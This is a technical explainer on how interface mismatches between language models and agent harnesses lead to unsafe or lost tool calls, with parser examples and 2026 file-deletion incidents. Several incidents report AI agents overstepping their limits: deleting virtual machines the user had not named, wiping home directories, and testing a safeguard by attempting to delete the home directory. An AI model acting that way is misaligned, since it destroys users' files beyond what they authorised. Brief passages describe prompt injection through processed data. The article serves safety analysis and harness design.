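# How interface mismatches between language models and agent harnesses cause unsafe actions

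## How an agent harness turns model output into actions

An agent harness is the program that lets a large language model act on a computer. The model produces only text. The harness builds the model's prompt, reads the output, runs any tools specified in it (such as a shell command, a file edit or a database query) and adds the results to the next prompt. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are harnesses for programming work, and frameworks such as LangChain help developers build their own. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM-based agent as a model coupled with a harness, because a model alone does not determine what it can observe, which actions it may take or how the outcome is checked.

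The model and the harness depend on shared conventions about what a tool request looks like, where an output ends and whose words a message contains. These conventions vary from model to model and are often undocumented. When the model and the harness follow different conventions, the harness may ignore a request that the model made, or carry out something that neither the model nor the user asked for. Such failures are hard to foresee by reading the code. In ordinary software, the programmer sets the order of steps in advance, but *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that in an agent this order emerges during the run from the model's replies and the harness's reactions to them.

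### Model, serving stack and harness

Every action involves three parties. The model is a set of trained weights that continues a sequence of tokens. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes tokens as integers that index into the model's vocabulary; each stands for a word or part of a word. The company that trains the model sets, through its training examples, the syntax the model will use to call tools.

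The serving stack converts the harness's messages into a token sequence, runs the model on it and returns the output to the harness through an API as a structured reply. OpenAI and Anthropic run the serving stacks for their own closed models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run on whatever server software the operator picks, such as vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp or Ollama. The operator may be a company that neither trained the model nor wrote the server software.

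The harness can come from the model's developer, as Codex does, from a separate project such as the coding harness Pi, or from the business that deploys the agent. The boundary between the harness and the serving stack also varies. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) describes some agents that receive ready-made tool calls from a provider and others whose serving or harness layer extracts them from generated text. The agent library smolagents uses ready-made tool calls when it receives them and otherwise extracts them from the text.

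### One request through the loop

Suppose a user types "The total in cart.py ignores the discount. Fix it." into a coding harness with two tools, one for reading files and one for editing them.

The harness first assembles a list of messages. Each message has a role, which is a label for its source and also affects how much weight it carries. Bolin gives the order of priority in Codex as system, developer, user, assistant. Codex places several messages before the one the user typed. A developer message explains the sandbox (the limits on which files and network connections a shell command can reach) and when to ask the user for permission. Another message gives the working directory and the shell, and it has the user role even though the user didn't type it.

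With the messages the harness sends its tool definitions. Each contains a schema, a machine-readable statement of which arguments the tool accepts and of what type. Harnesses usually write these in JSON, a plain-text notation for named values:

```json
{
  "name": "edit_file",
  "description": "Replace one passage of text in a file.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path": {"type": "string"},
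      "old_text": {"type": "string"},
      "new_text": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["path", "old_text", "new_text"]
  }
}
```

Before the model reads this list, the serving stack flattens the messages and definitions into one text using a chat template, which sets out a conversation in the format that a given model was trained on. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used model library, compares two models built on the same base. Mistral-7B-Instruct expects a pair of instruction tags around each user message, while Zephyr-7B expects a label naming the speaker before every message. Either model performs far worse with the wrong markers. OpenAI (2025) likewise warns that its open-weight gpt-oss models will not work correctly without its Harmony format. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the server inserts tool definitions into the system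 message in a syntax that the model was trained on.

Many templates end with the opening of an assistant message. Without that opening, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, according to Hugging Face.

The model then continues the text, perhaps with a sentence about needing to see the file, followed by a request to read cart.py. Both are tokens in a single stream, and only agreed markers distinguish the request from the prose. The programmer Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, calls this "rather crude in-band signalling". A tool-call parser, usually part of the serving stack, searches the stream for the markers and extracts the tool's name and arguments. It identifies calls only by their pattern. vLLM's *Tool Calling* documents a parser for the xLAM family of models that also accepts JSON inside an ordinary code block, which is where a model would print a sample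 call while explaining something.

Next the harness receives the extracted call. It can check the arguments against the schema and ask the user for approval before it runs the function. The model has no part in this step; according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." Some tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers instead of in the harness, but conventional code still executes them. Software outside the model also provides the protections around a tool. Bolin writes that Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies, and that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

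When the arguments fail the check, the harness typically returns an error and the model tries again. Otherwise, the harness adds the tool's result to the conversation, with an identifier linking it to the call that produced it, and queries the model again. Codex sends the entire history each time, except when it has compacted a long conversation into a shorter form. The model's only information about the state of cart.py is therefore the text the harness put in the conversation. In the example, the model reads the file's contents, requests an edit, receives a confirmation and writes a closing message to the user.

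To recognise the end, the harness can look at the stop reason, a field in the API reply that gives the cause for which generation ended. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values:

- The model finished naturally.
- It is calling a tool.
- It reached the token limit set in the request.
- It filled its context window, the most text it can handle at once.
- It produced a stop string that the developer had chosen.
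- A tool loop on Anthropic's side paused.
- The model declined to respond.

Anthropic's standard loop keeps running tools while the stop reason is a tool call and exits on any other stop reason. According to Bolin, the Codex loop depends on the content of the model's output instead, and repeats until the model stops making tool calls and produces a message for the user. A reply can also reach the token limit partway through a tool call, and Anthropic tells developers to retry the request with a higher limit when this happens.

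### One call in three forms

The edit to cart.py exists in three forms on its way to the disk. The model's raw output, in the style that Hugging Face's *Tool use* shows for a Hermes model, is a line of JSON between an opening and a closing tool-call tag. Without the tags it looks like this:

```
{"name": "edit_file", "arguments": {"path": "cart.py", "old_text": "return subtotal", "new_text": "return subtotal - discount"}}
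```

The parser removes the tags, and the serving stack returns an API object. In the format that Codex uses, it would be:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_17",
  "name": "edit_file",
  "arguments": "{\"path\": \"cart.py\", \"old_text\": \"return subtotal\", \"new_text\": \"return subtotal - discount\"}"
}
```

The harness decodes the arguments, looks up the function of that name and calls it:

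```python
edit_file(path="cart.py",
          old_text="return subtotal",
          new_text="return subtotal - discount")
```

Only this last form changes the file. Implementations of the middle form are already slightly incompatible. OpenAI's API delivers the arguments as a JSON string, while Hugging Face's library expects a dictionary, and Hugging Face warns that passing it the string may cause errors or strange model behaviour.

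### Why a new endpoint or a new model changes the result

An endpoint is the address at which a serving stack offers a model. Two endpoints can offer the same weights but build different prompts from the same request or parse the same output differently. Bolin says that Codex can connect to any server that implements OpenAI's interface, and that another server could arrange the prompt differently.

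In *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, Tang and Zheng (2026) sent four serving stacks equivalent requests with tools attached. Ollama rejected the request for the small models Phi-3 and Gemma-3 before either had generated anything, although the same weights ran under llama.cpp. In its default configuration, vLLM refused the request regardless of the model. SGLang accepted it but returned the call as plain text. The vLLM and SGLang probes covered only two small models, and Ollama's list of rejected models can change with each release. The test harness recorded each rejection as an ordinary assistant message, as if the model had replied without calling a tool.

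In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) kept the model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and the test cases fixed and changed only the adapter, meaning the chat template and the parser together. The score on a set of simple function-calling problems rose from 0.00 to 0.96. They then swapped the two components separately, over 200 requests. The server recognised no calls with the original pair, or when only the template or only the parser was replaced. With both replaced, it recognised 196. vLLM's documentation recommends the original parser for the wider Qwen2.5 family. Wang and Sang also replayed 4,254 stored outputs and found none that this parser should have accepted under its own rules but didn't, so the parser was not broken.

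However, executing more calls did not guarantee that more tasks were solved. On 115 simulated customer-service tasks, the matched adapter raised the number of executed calls from 0 to 636, but solved tasks rose only from 7 to 10, an increase that chance could explain.

Moonshot AI, which develops the open-weight model Kimi K2, reports in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* that the model performs inconsistently across API vendors, and it offers a public test for comparing them. Such variation can also come from the weights, not just from templates and parsers. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) notes that a provider may have compressed or retrained the weights it advertises under a model's name.

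When no parser matches a tool call's format, the call usually stays in the reply as text. *Your model isn’t bad at tool calling. Your serving stack is* (Wilson, 2026), a guide from the voice-agent company LiveKit, describes agents that read their tool calls out loud. Users can hear that failure, but in a coding agent they might see only that nothing happened.

Changing the model under a fixed harness can have the same kind of effect. In Tang and Zheng's tests on Ollama, Llama-3.2 returned structured calls, while Qwen2.5-Coder returned text. Ronacher found a subtler case in Pi, whose edit tool takes a list of replacements. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields to the entries, which older Claude models had not done. In the calls he inspected, the replacement text was correct, but Pi rejected the calls because the extra fields broke the schema. Opus 4.8 failed about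 20% of the time when continuing one user's session, but a fresh one-line request did not reproduce the fault.

Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained the newer models in a harness resembling Claude Code, which has a differently shaped edit tool and silently discards unknown fields. This is a guess, since he cannot see the training, but Anthropic's documentation lends it some support by stating that Claude calls certain tools more reliably because it was trained on their exact schemas. The fault disappeared in his runs when he turned on strict mode, which blocks any token that would break the schema. Strict mode only helps if the endpoint enforces it. OpenAI does, but vLLM's documentation for version 0.23.0 says that the server accepts the setting and ignores it.

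### Where the conventions have to agree

A contract mismatch, in which the model and the harness follow different conventions for what a message means, can occur at five points in the loop.

| Step of the loop | Convention | What both sides must agree on |
|---|---|---|
| The harness sends messages and the template renders them | Roles | Which labels exist, and how much authority each carries |
| The model writes a call and the parser looks for it | Call format | Which markers open and close a call, and what notation stands between them |
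| The harness checks the call | Arguments | Names, types and nesting, and what happens to a field that the schema does not list |
| The serving stack reports why generation ended | Ending | Whether the output is complete, and whether the harness should act, wait or ask again |
| The harness appends the tool's output | Results | Which call a result answers, and in what form and order results return. Mistral's template, for instance, raises an error in vLLM unless each call's identifier has exactly nine digits |

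## What an interface contract is and when a mismatch is unsafe

An interface contract is what each side of an interface must provide and may rely on, whether someone wrote it down or both sides merely assume it. Programmers have a method for writing it down, called design by contract: they attach conditions to each piece of code, and the computer checks them while the program runs. Greiner, Bühlmann and colleagues, in *Automated Generation of Code Contracts*, describe three kinds of condition:

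- A precondition must hold before a piece of code runs, and the caller is responsible for it.
- A postcondition must hold afterwards, and the code that ran is responsible for it.
- An invariant describes the valid states of an object, and must hold at the start and end of every public operation on it.

A simple example of an interface contract is the one for a stack, a pile of items from which a program can take only the top one. Taking an item requires that the stack not be empty (a precondition), and adding one guarantees that the new item is on top (a postcondition). Most object-oriented software has no explicit contracts because writing them is laborious, so agents are not the only software that relies on unwritten assumptions. But in ordinary software a programmer can read the code on both sides of the interface, whereas the model's side of an agent's contract is learned in training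 and can't be read as code.

### The contract between model and harness

In the cart.py example, the model is the caller and the harness carries out the request. The preconditions are that the reply is complete and that the call is in the format the parser expects, names an available tool and has arguments that fit the schema. The old text must also occur exactly once in the file, a precondition the schema cannot express because it describes only the arguments.

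The postcondition is that the harness replaced that passage once, changed nothing else and returned a result with the call's identifier. The invariant that the conversation matches what happened should also hold from turn to turn. For example, text under the assistant role should come from the model. The test harness that Tang and Zheng used broke this invariant when it stored a server's rejection as an assistant message.

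When the harness calls the model, its precondition is to send a prompt in the format the model was trained on. The postcondition would be a reply in the agreed call format, but training alone cannot guarantee this, as the invented fields in Ronacher's sessions show. The harness therefore has to check every reply against that format. Ordinary software has techniques for making such checks and for deciding which side is to blame when one fails.

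### A definition of mismatch

Let x be an output of the model. M(x) is the action that x denotes under the model's convention, meaning the call format and tool behaviour that its developer documented or trained it on. H(x) is the action that the harness runs. Either can be "no action". There is a contract mismatch when

```
M(x) ≠ H(x)
```

Now let E(a) be the set of effects of an action a, and A the set of effects that the user or operator authorised. The mismatch is unsafe when, in addition, at least one effect of H(x) lies outside A:

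```
E(H(x)) ⊄ A
```

The two conditions are independent, which gives four combinations.

| | All effects authorised | Some effect not authorised |
|---|---|---|
| H(x) = M(x) | The harness makes the edit that the call specifies and the user wanted | The harness faithfully runs a harmful command that the model wrote |
| H(x) ≠ M(x) | The parser misses a call and nothing happens | The harness deletes a different folder from the one that the call names |

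A tool call is only a request, so the harness may reject it. A rejection is part of the contract if the harness reports it to the model, but a call that is dropped without a report is a mismatch.

Users rarely spell out which actions they authorise, and they authorise fewer than the computer permits. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in Codex's full-access mode. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said this was "not how we want the system to behave" even in that mode, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*. Similarly, a user who approves the deletion of one folder has authorised only the loss of that folder, whatever else the command does.

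A mismatch that leads to no action cannot be unsafe in this sense. *Opus 4.7 Data Loss Crisis* (yurukusa, 2026), a personal page that tracks faults in Claude Code, lists a plausible example. Claude Code relied on a safety classifier hard-coded to Opus 4.6. When the default model became Opus 4.7 in April 2026, the classifier could not start and the harness blocked every shell command except reads. This fault stopped work but did not delete anything.

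The definition leaves out harm caused by inaction. The CyberSec Guru, a small security site, describes a Claude Code agent that noticed a runaway deletion and tried to kill the process. A safety classifier blocked it twice, and the deletion went on for four minutes. The blocked commands never ran, so they don't count as unsafe actions, but running them might have saved files.

The definition extends to messages from the harness to the model. For a message m, let S(m) be what m reports or asks under the harness's convention, and let R(m) be what the rendered text means under the model's convention. There is a mismatch when S(m) ≠ R(m). Suppose a harness cuts a long test log without marking the cut. Under the harness's convention, the message contains as much of the log as fits, but to the model it looks like a complete log. The mismatch itself executes nothing, but in its next call the model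 may release software whose tests failed. That call can satisfy M(x) = H(x) and still be unsafe, so anyone tracing the fault must also check the messages before it.

### The intent-execution gap

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon describe a related concept, the intent-execution gap, in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026). They ask whether the harness faithfully executes what the model intended, and whether the model receives an accurate report of what the harness did. A failure on one side affects the other, because a wrong edit corrupts the files and an incomplete report leads the model to reason from false premises.

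Their main example is an edit by text replacement. Suppose that two functions in cart.py end in the same line. The model has been reasoning about the first function and requests that "return subtotal" become "return subtotal - discount". The harness receives only the old text and the new text. An editor that replaces every match makes this change:

```diff
 def order_total(items, discount):
     subtotal = sum(items)
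-    return subtotal
+    return subtotal - discount

 def list_price(items):
     subtotal = sum(items)
-    return subtotal
+    return subtotal - discount
```

The second replacement breaks list_price, which has no discount to subtract. The tool's description was "Replace one passage of text in a file", so the call cannot mean two replacements. H(x) therefore differs from M(x), and the mismatch is mildly unsafe because the user asked only for a correct total. If the description had been "Replace every occurrence", the same call would have been careless, but the editor would have executed it faithfully.

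Replacing only the first match would also be wrong, because the call doesn't specify which match to use. When an output x is ambiguous under the convention, M(x) has no value, and any action other than a reported refusal counts as a mismatch. For example, Amazon's harness, Simple Strands Agent, rejects an edit whose old text matches in several places and gives the model feedback so that it can send a more precise one. It also rejects matches on part of a line because, as Amazon Science's *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* explains, a short fragment may also occur in a comment or a string, and even a unique fragment can produce a malformed edit.

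After each successful edit, the harness returns a diff, a listing of removed and added lines like the one above. A bare "edit succeeded" would look the same whether one line had changed or two. The diff cannot replace the refusal because it arrives after the edit. If the edit was wrong, the model has to choose between undoing it, repairing it and carrying on with files that may be corrupt. The unwanted lines also stay in the model's context, where Amazon Science warns that they can mislead it. A wrong edit to source code usually just wastes some tokens, but a deletion or a payment may be impossible to undo.

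### Convention in place of intention

Amazon's concept depends on what the model intended, and one objection is that this question may have no definite answer. A model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the serving stack often picks among them at random, so the same prompt can produce different calls on different runs. It is unclear what fact about the weights would determine which of the two lines the model "meant".

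Defining M(x) by convention avoids this problem. A C compiler translates a line of code according to the rules of the language, regardless of what its author intended. Similarly, a call that names cart.py means an edit to cart.py, whether or not anything inside the model amounts to wanting that edit. Conventions are also easier to check, because engineers who disagree about one can consult the documentation or a sample of the model's outputs.

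Documentation and training can conflict. In Wang and Sang's test of Qwen2.5-Coder, M(x) was a call according to the model's habit but plain text according to the server's documentation. Anyone judging whether there is a mismatch then has to specify which convention they are using.

A model's habits also don't define its convention precisely. If a model adds a certain field to a fifth of its calls, it is hard to say whether the field is part of the convention or an error. A sample call in an explanation can also have exactly the same form as a real one. Only the surrounding prose marks it as an example, and a parser ignores that prose.

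### Failures that are not mismatches

Many agent disasters involve no mismatch at all. In December 2025 Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac with a command that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduces:

```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The command `rm -rf` deletes folders with everything in them, and `~/` is shorthand for the user's home directory. The shell executed the command as written. The action itself was bad, and even a perfect parser would have passed it on.

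Poor judgement can have the same result even when the command contains no mistake. The technology article *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026) recounts a case from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6. A user told the model to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The model could not find them, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, ended the processes running there and force-deleted working copies of code. OpenAI attributes this to a tendency to treat whatever the user has not forbidden as allowed. Some would call that carelessness, and others would call it a misaligned goal, meaning one the user does not share. The difference matters for training, but in both cases M(x) equals H(x).

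The same holds for prompt injection. OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex system card defines it as an attacker's manipulation of a model through malicious instructions in user input or in data the model processes. If instructions on a web page lead a model to call a tool that uploads a password, the harness carries out the call as written. A mismatch over roles can make the attack easier, for example when a template formats a tool's output as a user message.

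An ordinary harness bug is harder to separate from a mismatch, because it too can make the executed action differ from M(x). Suppose an edit tool writes to the wrong file whenever two edits run at once. The model and harness interpret the call the same way, but the tool fails to carry it out, whichever model wrote it. The definition should therefore include only differences that arise from how the harness interprets x, not from how a tool carries out that interpretation. In a mismatch, each side may work correctly by its own rules, as the parser in Wang and Sang's experiment did. Trying a different model can help distinguish the two, since an ordinary bug will usually remain.

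### The 2026 file deletions

None of the three best-known deletions of 2026 has been proven to result from an interface mismatch. To prove that, an investigator would need the text the model wrote, the convention that applied to it and the command the computer ran. The public accounts rarely include all of these.

In the largest case, according to Guillemot's thread of posts *Bad news* (2026), agents had been filling /tmp, the folder for temporary files, and he asked Claude Fable 5 for a mechanism to contain them. Fable started a review of its design that he had not requested. The review set off a safety classifier, which switched the model to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 wrote a script that was supposed to delete only inside /tmp. It tested that safeguard by trying to delete his home directory, and the safeguard failed.

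*Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, gives a different cause. It reports that the test passed, but a cleanup step then reused a variable that still held the path of the home directory. Either way, the computer deleted about 700 GB by running a script as the model had written it, so the deletion itself does not qualify as an interface mismatch.

The automatic switch is a better candidate for a mismatch. Opus 4.8 took over a conversation that Fable 5 had begun, which would be a mismatch if some message in the history had a different meaning under Opus 4.8's conventions. Guillemot's thread contains no sign of this. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* suggests only that the downgrade may have contributed, which could mean that a less capable model made a worse mistake.

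The July deletions under GPT-5.6 involved HOME, an environment variable (a named value that the shell substitutes into commands) that holds the path of the user's home directory. Willison (2026) reproduces Sottiaux's explanation that most cases occurred in full-access mode, without the sandbox or automatic review, when the model tried to redefine HOME as a temporary directory and then deleted the home directory by mistake. The investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his Mac's home directory this way. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* attributes the loss to a review sub-agent (a helper agent) that expanded HOME wrongly and ran `rm -rf` on `/Users/mattsdevbox`. If the model wrote out that path itself, the harness carried out the command faithfully and there was no mismatch.

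A slightly different sequence would qualify. Suppose that a model sends these commands as two separate calls:

```
export HOME=/tmp/scratch
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

Suppose a model sets HOME to a temporary folder in one call and deletes the folder at $HOME in the next. If the shell stays open between calls, the second command deletes the temporary folder. If the harness opens a new shell for each call, HOME has its original value again and the same command deletes the user's real home directory. For a model trained on a persistent shell, this would be an unsafe mismatch, even though the harness parsed both calls correctly.

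Sottiaux did not say in his short statement whether anything like this happened. He promised a full post-mortem, according to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*. The remedies he announced do not settle the question either, because extra safeguards in the harness can stop a dangerous command regardless of which side caused it.

The third case comes from a Reddit post that its author later deleted. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported in September that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the mechanism. While rebuilding a test environment, the agent treated junctions, which are Windows entries that point to a folder elsewhere, as real folders and followed them into the live project. Whether this was an interface mismatch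 depends on which component followed the junctions. If the model wrote a command that follows junctions by design, the harness ran it as written. If the model called a tool described as emptying a single folder, and the tool went further, then H(x) was not M(x). The report attributes the error to "the AI agent", which covers both model and harness, so the case remains undecided.

A deletion in August may have involved a mismatch in the other direction, from harness to model. Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and erased it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. The technology site KOCPC traces the error to the path's notation. A Unix-style shell on Windows had written the home directory as /c/Users/harih/, which does not look like a home directory on an ordinary Unix system.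 This was a mismatch if Opus 5's training gave that notation no clear meaning; otherwise, the model drew a wrong conclusion from familiar notation.

The best candidates for unsafe mismatches are less famous, and concern commands that pass through two Windows shells with different rules for quotation marks. In an undated post on OpenAI's forum, *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a Codex user reports that the agent tried to delete a small test folder called "qa,comma" with this command:

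```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"qa,comma\""
```

PowerShell received the text and passed it to the older shell cmd, which ran rmdir, the command for removing folders. The command timed out after about 14 seconds, and almost everything in the workspace was gone. The user suspects that the folder's name was lost between the shells and that rmdir acted on the workspace instead. Someone replying on the forum promised to escalate the report for investigation. A Cursor user describes a similar loss in *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, where broken quoting turned a command to remove one folder into a recursive deletion from the root of the D: drive.

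If the hypothesis is right, whether this was an unsafe mismatch depends on which shell's quoting convention applies. In bash, the usual Unix shell, a backslash makes the quotation mark after it part of the text. PowerShell uses a different character for this, so the quotation mark ends the string. If the command is read according to a habit learned from bash, it removes one folder, and executing it was an unsafe mismatch. But Codex normally tells the model which shell it is using. If it did so here, PowerShell's rules applied, and the harness correctly passed on a command that contained a quoting mistake. Gizmochina (2026) reports a clearer case of such a mistake, because the user had named the shell in the request. The user asked Codex for a PowerShell script to remove Python cache folders, and an escaping error in the script wiped the F: drive.

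The Codex user proposes that the harness work out and log the absolute path before any recursive deletion, and refuse the deletion if the path is the workspace itself, its parent or the root of a drive. The refusal would have protected the files under either verdict. The log would record what H(x) was going to be, evidence that most of these cases lack.

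## Tool-call formats and the parsers that read them

Before a harness can check a tool call or ask the user about it, a parser has to find the call in the model's output. Model developers have no standard format for these calls, so a serving stack needs a different parser for almost every family of models. NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing (Dynamo)*, part of the documentation for a serving framework, lists about twenty parsers, including four for successive versions of DeepSeek's models. Between V3.2 and V4, DeepSeek changed a word in the outer tag from "function_calls" to "tool_calls".

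### One call in four formats

Suppose a harness offers a tool called get_weather, which takes a location, and a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. In the examples below, words in capitals stand for the markers the model writes around the tool call.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models use the Harmony format, which sorts output into channels. A sample conversation in *OpenAI harmony 响应格式*, a Chinese translation of OpenAI's guide, has reasoning in the analysis channel and a call in the commentary channel. The answer for the user goes into a channel named final. Ronacher gives this example of a call:

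```
BEGIN assistant CHANNEL commentary to=functions.get_weather
CONSTRAIN json BODY {"location": "San Francisco"} CALL
```

The recipient after "to=" is the tool. CONSTRAIN marks the body as JSON, and a serving stack can start constrained decoding, the technique behind strict mode, when it reaches this marker. CALL ends the message. Ordinary messages end with other markers, so the server can recognise a call by its ending as well as its recipient.

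Alibaba's Qwen3 writes a tool call as JSON between a pair of tags. According to Qwen's *Key Concepts*, a reply can contain several calls, each in its own tags, along with other text.

```
OPEN-CALL
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"location": "San Francisco"}}
CLOSE-CALL
```

Qwen3-Coder and Qwen3.5 keep the same outer tags but replace the JSON with further tags:

```
OPEN-CALL
FUNCTION get_weather
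PARAMETER location
San Francisco
END-PARAMETER
END-FUNCTION
CLOSE-CALL
```

Claude's format resembles this one, as far as Ronacher can reconstruct it from markup that has leaked into public text. Anthropic's *Define tools* reproduces part of Claude's prompt, which specifies that strings be written as they are and lists and objects in JSON. According to the prompt, the output need not be valid XML because regular expressions, which search for patterns in the text, will extract the call.

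Meta's Llama 3.1 can write a call as plain JSON with no tags around it:

```json
{"name": "get_weather", "parameters": {"location": "San Francisco"}}
```

Qwen3 labels a tool call's inputs "arguments", while Llama labels them "parameters". Grace Ableidinger and Sawyer Bowerman of the software company Red Hat warn that a parser written for one label may pass on an empty set of values when the model uses the other. The tool then runs with the wrong input.

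In JSON, a quotation mark or line break inside an argument must be escaped with a backslash, so the parser can always find where the argument ends. But a model that edits code has to escape hundreds of tokens correctly, and Ronacher found that Claude's invented fields appeared just after such long strings. Tags let the model write code without escaping it, but the parser then cannot reliably distinguish a closing tag from the same characters inside the code.

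### How a parser recognises a call

Suppose that Qwen3.5 thinks for a while, writes "I'll check the weather" and then makes the call. The vLLM parser for this format works roughly as follows:

1. It separates the reasoning from the rest. Qwen puts its thinking between two tags, and whatever precedes the closing one counts as reasoning.
2. It searches for the marker that opens a call. The text before that marker becomes the visible part of the reply.
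3. It reads the tool's name and collects the parameters with a regular expression, removing one line break from each end of a value because the template adds them.
4. It converts each value to the type in the tool's schema. The tags carry no types, so only the schema can settle whether "5" is a number or a string.
5. It builds the structured call for the API reply, and the server gives "tool call" as the stop reason.

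If the server streams its reply, the parser works on unfinished text, so it must hold back any characters that could be the beginning of a closing tag.

Many markers are control tokens, which are single entries in the model's vocabulary. A parser that compares token IDs can distinguish a control token from the same characters spelled out in ordinary tokens, but the two can look identical once the server decodes the tokens into text.

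### Calls that never run

In the most common parser failure, the parser leaves a tool call in the reply as text, and usually no action follows. This failure is also the best documented, with evidence from experiments by Tang and Zheng and by Wang and Sang, and from many bug reports. Some harnesses check for it. Ronacher examined Claude Code's compressed source and found that it searches the visible text for leaked call markup and asks the model to try again if it finds any.

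A parser can also miss a call that the model writes inside its reasoning. *Fix Qwen3 reasoning tool calls embedded inside think* (ZenoAFfectionate, 2026), a patch proposed for vLLM, reports that Qwen3.5 sometimes writes a call before it closes its thinking. vLLM moved everything up to the closing tag into the reasoning field, then searched only the remaining text for calls. Several other users confirmed the fault. One tried the patch on Qwen3.6 and saw clean runs rise from about 20% to 40%, though over only 20 runs. *reasoning* (jatseng-ai, 2026) reports that the fault appeared with GLM-5.1 when the prompt exceeded about 8,000 tokens. The server then returned the stop reason for a finished answer, so a harness relying on that field would end the task there.

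How often this happens can depend on the server version. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026) records 22 failures in 36 test requests to Kimi K2.6 and attributes 18 of them to the parser or the API around it. Tool calls appeared in the reasoning, and some final answers were also misplaced. A newer build failed only twice, both times because the model asked a question instead of doing the task.

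A parser can also stop the program when a model's output matches none of the formats it accepts. In LangChain's issue 1358, from early 2023, a developer connected Google's Flan-T5 to a conversational agent. The agent's parser accepted a line starting with "AI:" as an answer, and a pair of lines starting with "Action:" and "Action Input:" as a call. Flan-T5 answered a greeting in plain prose without any of these labels, so LangChain raised the error "Could not parse LLM output". The same agent worked with OpenAI's models.

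A crash of this kind is at least visible. Users in the thread shared a workaround that catches the error, extracts the model's text from the error message and shows it as the answer. This works for a greeting, but if the text contains a call in some other format, the call disappears and the user sees what looks like a completed turn.

### One call executed out of several

Ableidinger and Bowerman describe parsers that return the first call in a reply and silently drop the rest. This can happen when a harness applies a rule from one format to another. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* describes a format, now out of date, in which a single outer block held all the calls, and developers told the API to stop generating at the end of that block. The same rule would cut off a Qwen3 reply after one call, because each call has its own outer tags.

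In real cases, missing calls are harder to attribute to the parser. According to an older version of the vLLM documentation, Llama 3 does not support parallel calls. In NVIDIA's tests, gpt-oss-120b returned a single structured call when the prompt required several. However, NVIDIA classed 12 of that model's 14 failures as model behaviour or as needing inspection, so the parser may not have dropped any calls.

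The direct result is that only the first call runs. This is mostly harmless when the calls are independent, like two weather lookups, but worse when they depend on each other. If a model asks to delete an old backup and write a new one, and only the deletion runs, the user loses the old backup without getting the replacement they agreed to.

### Stray text inside a call

A parser can also make the opposite error and treat text outside the call as part of it. Ableidinger and Bowerman mention parsers that take arguments from the reasoning instead of the call, but they give no example. If the value has the right type, the tool runs with a value that the model didn't put in the call, so the action is unintended.

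A similar error affects the tool's name. eous (2026), in *[Bugfix] Sanitize malformed tool call recipients in Harmony parser*, reports that some gpt-oss models occasionally put a channel marker directly after the recipient. vLLM's parser then treated the marker and the word "commentary" as part of the name, so a call to "bash" became a call to a tool that does not exist. A harness can only reject such a call or crash on it. Either outcome is safer than acting on a wrong argument. Tool names come from a short fixed list, so almost any extra text makes them invalid, but a file path or search term with extra text may still be accepted.

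### Text that only mentions a call

A model may write out a tool call without making one, such as when it quotes a log or considers a step that it then rejects. The xLAM parser treats JSON in a code block or inside thinking tags as a call, according to zuxin666 (2025), who contributed the parser to vLLM. If a user asks an xLAM model what a request to delete a branch would look like, the server may return the sample in the answer as a call.

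The repairs for lost calls make it more likely that a harness will run a call the model only drafted. ZenoAFfectionate's patch moves any complete call out of the reasoning so that the parser can find it. vLLM's *qwen3 reasoning parser* now treats the marker that opens a call as the end of the reasoning, because Qwen3.5 may start a call without closing its thinking first. Both repairs treat a call in the reasoning as final. Often it is, but a model may also draft a call while weighing options, and a draft that it abandons in the next sentence has exactly the same form as a final call. Qwen's *Function Calling* warns of a similar problem with formats that mark calls with ordinary words, since a reasoning model may write those words while thinking.

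A parser that accepts bare JSON anywhere in the model's output can also mistake quoted text for a tool call. If a model summarises an email and quotes a line that happens to be a well-formed call, the parser will return that line as a call, so the email's author has chosen the action. Unlike in ordinary prompt injection, the model only repeated some text, so M(x) is no action while H(x) is the call in the email. Requiring a control token around every call removes most of this risk, provided that the parser checks token IDs rather than decoded text.

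The same confusion can damage a genuine call. NVIDIA asked models to pass a string containing text that looks like a marker. With Gemma 4, the parser returned an SQL query that ended just before that text, and the text was not preserved intact with GLM 5.1 or MiniMax 2.7 either. A database would probably reject a query that ends inside a quoted string, but a tool that writes files would save the shortened text and report success. This could easily happen to a programmer working on a parser or a chat template.

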